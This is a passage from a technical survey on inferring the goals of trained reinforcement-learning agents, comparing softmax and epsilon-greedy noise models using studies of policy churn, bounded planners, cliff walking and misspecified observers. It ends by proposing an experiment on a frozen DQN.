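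The greedy choice in a state also changes during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single update changes it on 15 Atari games, by comparing the network just before and just after the update on states from the agent's memory. The highest-valued action changed in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, a refinement of the DQN, and in about 6% for a variant of a larger agent called R2D2. They had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the DQN, how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000, but they measured about one.

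Over the ten million updates of a typical run, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times. Many of these changes are harmless. In Pong, about 5% of greedy actions still changed with each update after the agent had reached arguably optimal play.

Schaul and colleagues attribute the churn to noisy updates to a network in which each update can affect every state. When they replaced most of the learning network with a linear model, the churn dropped sharply. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how changes in the values and the policy cause further changes in each other during training.

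Churn can serve as exploration. DoubleDQN learned well on many games with ε set to zero after a short initial phase. Its performance often collapsed when the researchers also removed most of the churn by having the agent act on an older copy of the network, updated only every 120,000 frames. A training log with ε = 0 may therefore contain plenty of variation that doesn't come from random action selection.

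The evidence that churn favours small mistakes is good but incomplete. In Catch, a toy game with known correct values, after training had converged the greedy action rarely changed in states where the choice mattered, and most changes occurred where it made no difference. On Atari, a learning rule that widens the gaps between estimated values also reduced churn substantially. But Schaul and colleagues found that most switches were not between actions with identical effects, and they say only that churn "likely prefers" actions that are nearly the best according to the network, whose estimates may be far from Q*.

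### The same mistake at every visit

Churn ends when training stops, so the action the network ranks first in each state no longer changes. With exploration off, the agent takes that action on every visit. Its errors may still look like softmax noise across states, even though its choice within any one state never varies.

A noise model with independent errors counts each repeated choice as new evidence. Suppose an agent has two actions at every corner of a building, and the better action is worth 0.1 more than the worse one. The agent passes 20 corners once each and chooses correctly, but it passes another corner 50 times and chooses wrongly each time. Under a rival goal, the better and worse actions are swapped at all 21 corners. With β = 10, softmax counts each choice as 1 nat, which gives 20 nats for the true goal and 50 against it, so the evidence favors the rival by 30 nats. With the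 epsilon-greedy likelihood and ε = 0.1, it favors the rival by 88 nats.

But the network made only 21 rankings, and 20 of them favour the true goal. An observer who counts each corner once gets a lead of 19 nats for the true goal. Counting this way is easy for a greedy agent. If the agent also explores, the observer can assume that softmax determines the greedy action once per state and that exploration adds independent random picks on each visit:

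P(moves in s) = sum over actions b of softmax(b | s) × P(moves | b is the greedy action)

The last factor, the epsilon-greedy probability of all the moves in that state, does not depend on the goal. Only the softmax factor depends on it, so the 50 visits to the bad corner can never count for more than 1 nat against the true goal. This likelihood still assumes that the rankings in different states are independent. A network usually treats similar states alike, so 20 similar corners may provide much less evidence than 20 separate decisions.

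A repeated mistake can also cost more than its action gap, which covers only a single mistake. Bellemare and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can eat cake for an immediate reward, at the risk of ending up in a bad state for good. Eating once is slightly worse than abstaining, and a policy of always eating loses up to twice as much. In general, if a wrong action with gap g returns the agent to the same state with probability p, then taking it on every visit costs

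g / (1 − γp)

In the five-cell maze, an agent that bumps into the wall once at M loses 0.09. If its network ranks that move highest, the agent never leaves M and loses 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, which is everything it could have earned. Occasional random moves can get such an agent out of M, so a small ε during evaluation may raise its score.

### Errors in policies and plans

To let past mistakes predict future ones, the noise has to apply to something that lasts longer than one action. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply softmax to whole policies:

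P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

where J(π) is the total discounted reward that the policy π is expected to earn. Their example is a person who can walk to work by three routes and has taken route A on four days running, although route B is shorter. Ordinary softmax, with the goal known, still predicts B on the fifth day, because it treats the earlier choices as irrelevant to the next one. Under the distribution over policies, the four days are evidence that this person's policy is to take A, so the model predicts A again.

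The observer also has to choose how policies are distributed before the reward is taken into account. Laidlaw and Dragan use a setting that favours policies with little randomness in each state. Under this setting, once the observer has seen the agent make a mistake at a corner, seeing it repeated there adds little evidence against the true goal. The strength of the evidence then depends on how much the mistake reduces the policy's expected reward, which does not grow as the observer watches for longer.

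There are far too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network to turn a random vector into a policy. The training objective favors both high reward and variety among the policies. They then sample 50,000 policies, record how each one plays, and train a second network to predict a player's next action from the moves so far.

The test of these predictions used recordings of people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, in three kitchens. Ordinary softmax predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The distribution over policies used only data from the current game, about three minutes long, but did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people. Softmax did worse partly because players often stood still. With those moments excluded, it improved but was still the least accurate of the three methods.

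The experiment shows that people repeat their mistakes, and a greedy network repeats its own even more consistently. But Laidlaw and Dragan gave their model the true reward and left inferring unknown rewards to later work. Inferring a trained agent's goal this way would take a lot of computation, because the observer would have to compute a new distribution over policies for every candidate goal.

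A mistake can also last for a whole plan. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model an agent that searches a limited number of states ahead, carries out the partial plan it finds, and then searches again. The size of each search is random, and so is the order in which the agent examines states, with a softmax preference for promising ones. The actions simply follow the plan. If such an agent wants a gem behind two locked doors, it may use its only key on the first door and then be unable to reach the gem. An observer can still infer that it wanted that gem, because a short search would have made opening the first door look like progress.

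Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this model with two softmax versions of Bayesian IRL. The first estimated action values by sampling the whole state space. The second was given the recorded paths in advance and concentrated its sampling on them, which would be impossible while watching an agent live. The table gives the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the record.

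| Task and number of goals | Limited-search planner | Softmax | Softmax with advance access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Doors, keys and gems, 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Spelling words with blocks, 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Computer intrusion, 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The scores in the softmax column are low mostly because the value estimates often did not converge. With advance access, softmax ranked the true goal first more often than the planner did on all four tasks, even though the planner model had generated the imperfect paths. The planner gave the true goal a higher average probability on every task except the taxi task, for instance 0.90 against 0.45 on the word task. That may be partly because the researchers fixed the softmax noise parameter at 1 in tasks where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. The differences in value between actions are small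 on that scale, so even strong preferences counted as weak evidence under the softmax model. The results mainly show that the planner is faster in large state spaces, and they provide less evidence about whether its account of mistakes is better.

The planner was also tested on agents that did not match its model. On the gem task, its accuracy was 0.73 for agents that matched the model, 0.58 for reinforcement learning agents that chose by softmax, 0.80 for optimal agents and 0.79 for five people. On the word task, the corresponding figures were 0.87, 0.82, 0.80 and 0.73. None of the agents was epsilon-greedy. The drop to 0.58 is a reason not to use the planner for trained agents by default. A Q-network does not search when it acts, so its mistakes need not resemble those of a short search.

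In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) add random slips to the planner. With a small fixed probability, the agent takes a random action other than the planned one, so it is epsilon-greedy around its plan. They asked people to guess an agent's goal from animations and compared the guesses with those of several models. On the gem task, softmax matched people's guesses slightly better than the full model when the agent had only slipped, and much worse when it had followed a bad plan. Like the maze study of Baker and colleagues, this experiment tested how people interpret mistakes, so it is not evidence about how agents make them.

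### Values that allow for exploration

An agent can also depart from Q* because its values correctly take its own random moves into account. The standard illustration is cliff walking. The agent crosses a grid 12 cells wide and four high, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten cells between those corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest path runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps. A path one row higher takes 15.

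With ε = 0.1, the agent steps down at random with probability 0.025 in each of the ten cells next to the cliff, so it falls on about 22% of crossings, which adds an expected penalty of about 22. One row higher, a fall requires two random steps down in close succession, and the risk is about 0.6%. This safer path takes two extra steps, which is worthwhile for an agent that keeps exploring.

Q-learning nevertheless learns the path along the edge, because its values leave out the cost of later random moves. A related method called SARSA uses the target

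r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the agent really takes next, random or not. Its values therefore include that cost, and it learns to keep away from the edge.

Under Q*, the first step away from the edge is a mistake that reduces the return by 2. An observer who uses the epsilon-greedy likelihood with Q* would see the SARSA agent make this mistake almost every time it reaches that cell. The log-likelihood of 100 such decisions is about 325 nats lower under the true reward than under a reward that penalises walking beside the cliff. Softmax over Q* fails in the same way when the reward is flexible. Skalse and Abate's theorem does not help, because it requires the agent's most frequent action to be the best one under Q*.

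The remedy is to compute the values that an exploring agent would have. In the Bellman equation, the observer replaces the maximum with a weighted average of the maximum and the mean:

Q(s,a) = E[ r + γ( (1 − ε) max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) + ε mean over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ) ]

The detour is then the best choice, and the true reward explains it. Maximum causal entropy makes a similar allowance, but for softmax randomness.

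The observer has to look up the learning rule as well as the action rule. An ordinary DQN learns by Q-learning, but the R2D2 variant of Dabney and colleagues uses a form of expected SARSA, which averages over the possible next actions. The difference can matter even at small exploration rates. At ε = 0.01, falls still lower the expected return of the path along the edge by about 2.5, so the detour remains slightly better, but at 0.001 the edge is better. The relevant rate is the one used during training, since an agent that learned the detour will keep taking it after someone sets ε to zero.

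### Checking a program for the source of its errors

With a simulator, an observer can put a trained agent back in the same state 100 times and tell its random slips from its habits. An observer of people usually cannot do this, because they see each situation only once. At ε = 0.05 with 18 actions, the greedy action will appear about 95 times and the random picks will scatter over the others. If the frequent action is a poor one for the goal the observer has assumed, either the network has a settled error or the assumed goal is wrong. For agents with a memory of earlier frames, such as R2D2, the observer must restore that memory as well as the game state.

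Setting ε to zero removes the random picks, and for agents like Rainbow the observer can also switch off the noise in the weights. Every remaining departure from the best action comes from the agent's values, and the observer can count it once per state. The observer needs many different starting states instead of many repetitions to get enough evidence.

Comparing saved copies of the network from late in training gives a rough measure of how far to trust its ranking of actions in each state. If the greedy action in a state keeps changing between consecutive copies, the network has no firm ranking there, and the final copy's choice is weak evidence about the goal. If the action has stayed the same through thousands of updates, the choice is less likely to be due to chance, though the network may still be consistently wrong.

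The observer can even read the action values directly, which reveals how much the agent stands to lose by its own estimates. For a network that has learned Q* well, rearranging the Bellman equation gives the training reward of any action:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

A trained agent's value estimates contain errors, which can mask the effect of small rewards. Taking the maximum in the learning target also tends to make the estimates too high, most of all where several actions have similar values.

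Some learning rules distort the values on purpose. Bellemare and colleagues tested one called advantage learning, which lowers the value of every inferior action at each update by a fraction α of its current gap from the best action. The rule beat the ordinary DQN on 37 of 60 Atari games and did worse on one, so designers have good reason to use it. The best action stays the best, but the gaps end up 1/(1 − α) times too large. With α = 0.9, an action that is really 1 worse than the best appears 10 worse, and the formula above makes its reward 9 too low. An observer who knows the rule can correct this by adding α times the learned gap to the reward the formula gives.

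## Tests of inference under the wrong noise model

An observer without access to an agent's program has to guess how the agent makes mistakes. Several researchers have measured how much a wrong guess harms inference by simulating an agent with one action rule and inferring its goal with a noise model built for another.

### Deterministic agents with biased values

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied how human biases affect IRL by simulating eight kinds of irrational agent, each with one part of the Bellman equation changed. An optimistic agent, for example, overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a short-sighted one plans only a few steps ahead.

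One of the eight agents chooses by softmax, and none is epsilon-greedy. The other seven always take the action with the highest value according to their distorted calculations, so they resemble a trained network with exploration off. The resemblance isn't exact, because a bias such as optimism distorts values in much the same way everywhere, while a network's errors are less regular. (The paper uses "greedy" differently, for an agent that considers only immediate reward.)

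The main test used 20 randomly generated decision problems with ten states and two actions each. The observer watched up to 30 steps and computed exact posterior probabilities for 64 candidate rewards. The score was the average negative log-probability of the true reward, so lower is better. An observer that considered all 64 rewards equally likely would score ln 64 = 4.16 nats.

When the observer used the correct model of each agent, every kind of irrationality except one could make the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. When it assumed softmax with β = 10 for every agent, the scores worsened by far more than they differed between kinds of irrationality. The observer could even do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

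In one small grid-world example, a short-sighted agent walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is beyond its planning horizon. The softmax observer assumes that the agent knew about both and concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more than the nearby one.

Part of the harm probably came from fixing β at 10, since under softmax each repeat of a consistent mistake counts as new evidence. A lower β would have made the observer less confident in its wrong answers, but Chan, Critch and Dragan did not test a fitted value.

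The same pattern appeared in a simulated driving task, where a car merges between two others and the observer infers which of four weights the driver puts on keeping up speed. With the correct model, the score was 0.69 nats for a driver who planned three steps ahead and 1.38 for one who planned seven. The second figure is very close to ln 4, so the observer learned almost nothing from the better driver, who merged in much the same way whatever the weight. As before, assuming the wrong model hurt inference more than this difference in planning did.

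An observer who assumed the right kind of bias in the agent but the wrong strength often did much better than one who assumed softmax. This suggests that, when observing a trained agent, getting the form of its action rule right matters more than knowing the exact value of ε, although the experiment did not include exploration.

The finding that irrational agents can be more informative than rational ones does not extend to epsilon-greedy agents. In one of the paper's proofs, an agent chooses between an action worth 1, 2, 3 or more and another worth 0. A rational agent always takes the first, so its behaviour contains no information about that action's value. A softmax agent's choice frequencies reveal the value, but an epsilon-greedy agent's are the same whatever the value is.

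Hong and Bhatia (2022) followed this up with theory in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but also found conditions under which the error grows at most in proportion to the error in the noise model. They checked both results on control tasks with simulated and human data.

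### Random slips and consistent distortions

A bachelor's thesis from Delft compares random mistakes with consistent ones. Perdikis (2023), in *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*, simulated experts crossing a grid of 25 cells from one corner to the opposite one. He gave 200 of their paths at a time to a maximum-entropy method, and repeated each condition 100 times. The experts had one of three kinds of noise:

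- Random actions: at each step, the expert picks uniformly at random with a fixed probability, which is the epsilon-greedy rule.
- Bias: before the run, some of the action probabilities in the optimal policy change to one quarter, and all 200 paths follow the resulting policy.
- Sparse noise: most experts are optimal, but a certain share of them take a wrong action on half of their steps.

Random actions did little harm. An agent that planned with the inferred reward always reached the goal when the noise probability was below 0.7. It failed in 2 of 100 runs at 0.7 and in 17 at 0.8. Sparse noise never caused a failure, even when 80% of the experts were bad. But with bias, some runs failed at a noise probability of 0.05, and failures became more common from 0.15 up.

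The results for random actions fit Skalse and Abate's theorem. Even at ε = 0.8, a single best move has probability 0.4 and each of the other three has 0.2, so the best move is still the most frequent. Under sparse noise, the bad experts take the best move half the time and split the rest among the other three moves. The theorem assumes unlimited data and softmax over Q*, which may be why the maximum-entropy method still failed occasionally at the highest noise levels.

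Perdikis also measured how far each inferred reward was from the reward the same method recovered from perfect experts. Random actions produced the largest deviation, about 120% at the highest noise level, against about 35% for bias, but the rewards inferred from biased experts led to more failures. The gaps that a softmax observer infers shrink as ε rises, from 3.61/β at ε = 0.1 to 0.69/β at ε = 0.8. A large deviation may therefore show only that the observer got the size of the reward wrong, and a reward with a small deviation can still lead the agent away from the goal.

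The thesis probably understates the danger of consistent mistakes. If the optimal policy always takes a single best action in a state, the change to its probabilities can make a wrong action at most as likely as the best one, never certain. Perdikis also used only one inference method, so the thesis provides no evidence on whether an epsilon-greedy likelihood or a lapse term would have done better.

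### A softmax score for epsilon-greedy policies

The most direct test of softmax on epsilon-greedy agents is in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, which was written to score how strongly an agent's behaviour points to a goal. The score is the number of nats by which a softmax model of an agent pursuing the goal predicts the agent's moves better than random guessing, summed over an episode. The model uses the smoothed values of maximum causal entropy, and the observer fits β.

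The test environment is a grid of 40 cells. The agent starts in one top corner and has to reach the other, but the top row between them is a cliff. At each step there is a 30% chance that wind blows the agent one cell upwards. The goal gives a reward of 10, each step on the cliff −10 and every other step −1. The researchers scored epsilon-greedy versions of the optimal policy with both the true reward and a reward that a small neural network fitted to the behaviour.

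The last column below is a rough estimate of what the correct epsilon-greedy likelihood would have scored. It assumes four possible moves, a single best move in each state and the same number of moves per episode.

| Exploration rate | Softmax, true reward | Softmax, fitted reward | Epsilon-greedy, true reward (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8 | 34.3 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 | 28 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 | 22 |
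| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 9 |

Random moves are unpredictable, so any model's score has to fall as ε rises. At ε = 0.1, a correct model would lose about a quarter of its score, while softmax with the true reward loses 94%. Most of the drop between ε = 0 and ε = 0.1 therefore seems to come from the noise model, although the paper treats the decline as the expected result of a less optimal policy.

The cliff is probably the cause. As with the gaps of 1 and 100, rare but very bad mistakes force the fitted β so low that the model predicts the agent's ordinary moves poorly.

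At ε = 0.1, the fitted reward predicts the agent's behavior better than the true reward does, by 23.7 nats per episode. A Bayesian observer who considered both would typically reject the true reward after watching a single episode. The same error occurred in the constructed example of the robot on the ledge, but here it occurs in a standard test environment, even though the observer fits β.

The fitted reward's score is close to the estimated maximum at ε = 0.1 but well below it at 0.5. One reason may be that the reward depends only on the agent's position, so it can't always make all the wrong actions in a state equally bad, as an exact fit requires. The scores measure only prediction, not whether the fitted reward would lead a new agent to the goal.

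### People who learn by epsilon-greedy

An observer can know the action rule exactly and still be wrong about the values behind it. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a simulated person choosing among four slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. A robot sees which machine the person asks for, but not the payouts, and decides which one to play.

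In one version, the person is an epsilon-greedy learner, who picks a machine at random with probability 0.1 and otherwise asks for the one that has paid best so far. The researchers compared a robot that knew this with one that assumed the person already knew the best machine and picked at random with the same probability. The second robot was therefore wrong only about what the person knew.

After five choices, the log-density of the true payout chances was 0.49 under the correct model and −0.23 under the wrong one. The prior has a log-density of zero, so the robot with the wrong model would have done better to ignore the person. When the person knew the best machine and the robot correctly assumed this, the log-density after five choices was 1.55.

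The researchers then trained robots to help one kind of person and tested them on others. The table shows how much the number of payouts over 50 rounds changed compared with no help. The "softmax learner" prefers machines it is uncertain about and chooses with softmax noise.

| Actual person | Robot expects epsilon-greedy learner | Robot expects softmax learner | Robot expects informed person |
|---|---|---|---|
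| Epsilon-greedy learner | +2.13 | −2.20 | −3.95 |
| Softmax learner | +1.76 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Informed person | +0.24 | +1.28 | +1.46 |

The robot that expected an epsilon-greedy learner helped all three learners, while the other two robots harmed the epsilon-greedy learner. If this held more widely, it would be a reason to assume epsilon-greedy when in doubt. But the two learners also differ in their preference for uncertain machines, so the noise may not explain the result. The robot that expected an epsilon-greedy learner did harm in one case, when the person used a near-optimal strategy and needed no help.

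The results apply to a training log, where early choices come from poor estimates. They matter less for an agent whose training has finished. In 2026, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended the problem from slot machines to tasks with many states. They proved guarantees for inferring the learner's reward but did not consider how to help the learner.

### Trusting an expert too much

In *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025), a learner chooses among actions with unknown payoffs alongside an expert who is supposed to know the best one. The learner sees the expert's outcomes but not its actions. It assumes that every outcome came from the best action, so it allows for no mistakes by the expert.

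If the expert sometimes takes an action other than the best one, the learner settles on the candidate world whose best action gives outcomes most like the expert's. When mistakes are rare, this is still the true world, but the learner takes longer to find it. If an adversarial expert produces misleading outcomes above some rate, the learner becomes certain of a false world and keeps losing reward indefinitely.

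The main test used 500 candidate worlds with 20 actions each, and an expert that took the best action half the time and a random one otherwise. The trusting learner, which assumed the expert always took the best action, kept losing a lot of reward. The set-up made this assumption especially dangerous because the best action in the true world always produced the outcome 2. The learner gave any other outcome probability zero in that world, so the first one it saw permanently ruled out the true world. With this expert, nearly half of all outcomes would do so. An observer that assumes exact optimality makes the same error when it sees a single random move.

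Jarne Ornia and colleagues fix this by having the learner infer the expert's policy along with the state of the world. The learner starts with a broad prior over how often the expert takes each action. At each step it learns from either the expert's outcome or its own, whichever should be more informative about the best action. In the same test, this learner inferred that the expert was unreliable and relied on its own experience.

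An IRL observer can't copy this remedy directly, since it receives no rewards to learn from. The prior also treats the expert's habits as unrelated to which action is best, which works when the outcomes are informative. But an observer that sees only actions can't infer the agent's goal from them if it assumes they are unrelated to that goal. A lapse term avoids this problem by assuming that only a share of the actions are unrelated to the goal.

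### Comparisons on human choices

Psychologists also fit epsilon-greedy and softmax to the same records of people choosing between slot machines. *Altered Statistical Learning and Decision-Making in Methamphetamine Dependence* fitted both, along with three other rules, to the choices of a control group and people who had recently stopped using methamphetamine. Each game had only two machines, so an observer can tell the two rules apart only by checking whether mistakes become rarer as the difference in value between the machines grows.

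A task with more options distinguishes softmax from epsilon-greedy better, because only softmax predicts that people will favour the second-best option over worse ones. *A spiking Basal Ganglia model of synchrony, exploration and decision making* describes a well-known task of this kind by Daw and colleagues, in which people choose among four machines 300 times while the average payoffs drift.

The description counts every choice of an inferior machine as exploration. That count alone can't distinguish the two rules, and it includes cases where the person was wrong about which machine was best. Researchers have to infer people's estimates using a model of how people learn, so an error in that model can look like evidence for one rule or the other. They could read a trained network's estimates directly.

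### Trained agents

Recent work on agents trained by reinforcement learning has mostly kept softmax. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then placed them in new mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first. They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses between two objects by softmax over their scores. In 89.7% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

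This is good evidence that the agents had consistent preferences, but not that their mistakes followed softmax. The measure tests only which object is chosen more often, and a model with a ranking and a constant error rate could do equally well. Each choice between objects also results from many moves, so it is weak evidence about the noise in any single move. The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a network to output action probabilities, so they were not epsilon-greedy.

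New methods for recovering rewards also build on the softmax model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) estimates the agent's action probabilities with an ordinary classifier, then derives the reward from them. It recovers rewards better than an earlier method of the same kind. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) learns softmax-style action values and subtracts the discounted value of the next state to get the reward. Better estimation doesn't help if the agent is epsilon-greedy, because even exact action probabilities would lead to a reward that makes every mistake equally bad.

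None of these experiments compares all four methods (softmax, an epsilon-greedy likelihood, a mixture with lapses and a loss bound) on the same trained agents. The chain experiment came closest, but it covered only two of the methods, with different samplers. Orseau and colleagues used hand-steered paths, and the simulated agents of Zheng and colleagues all followed softmax.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run in a small environment. Researchers could train one DQN, freeze its weights and record its play at ε = 0, 0.01 and 0.1. Each method would get the same records, candidate rewards and planner, with β fitted wherever a method uses it. The correct reward would be the one the network was trained on, after any clipping. Researchers could repeat the test with an agent that acts on the exact Q* to separate the effect of exploration from that of errors in the learned Q-values.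 They could then plan with each inferred reward in mazes the agent had never seen and measure how much true reward the resulting policies lose.
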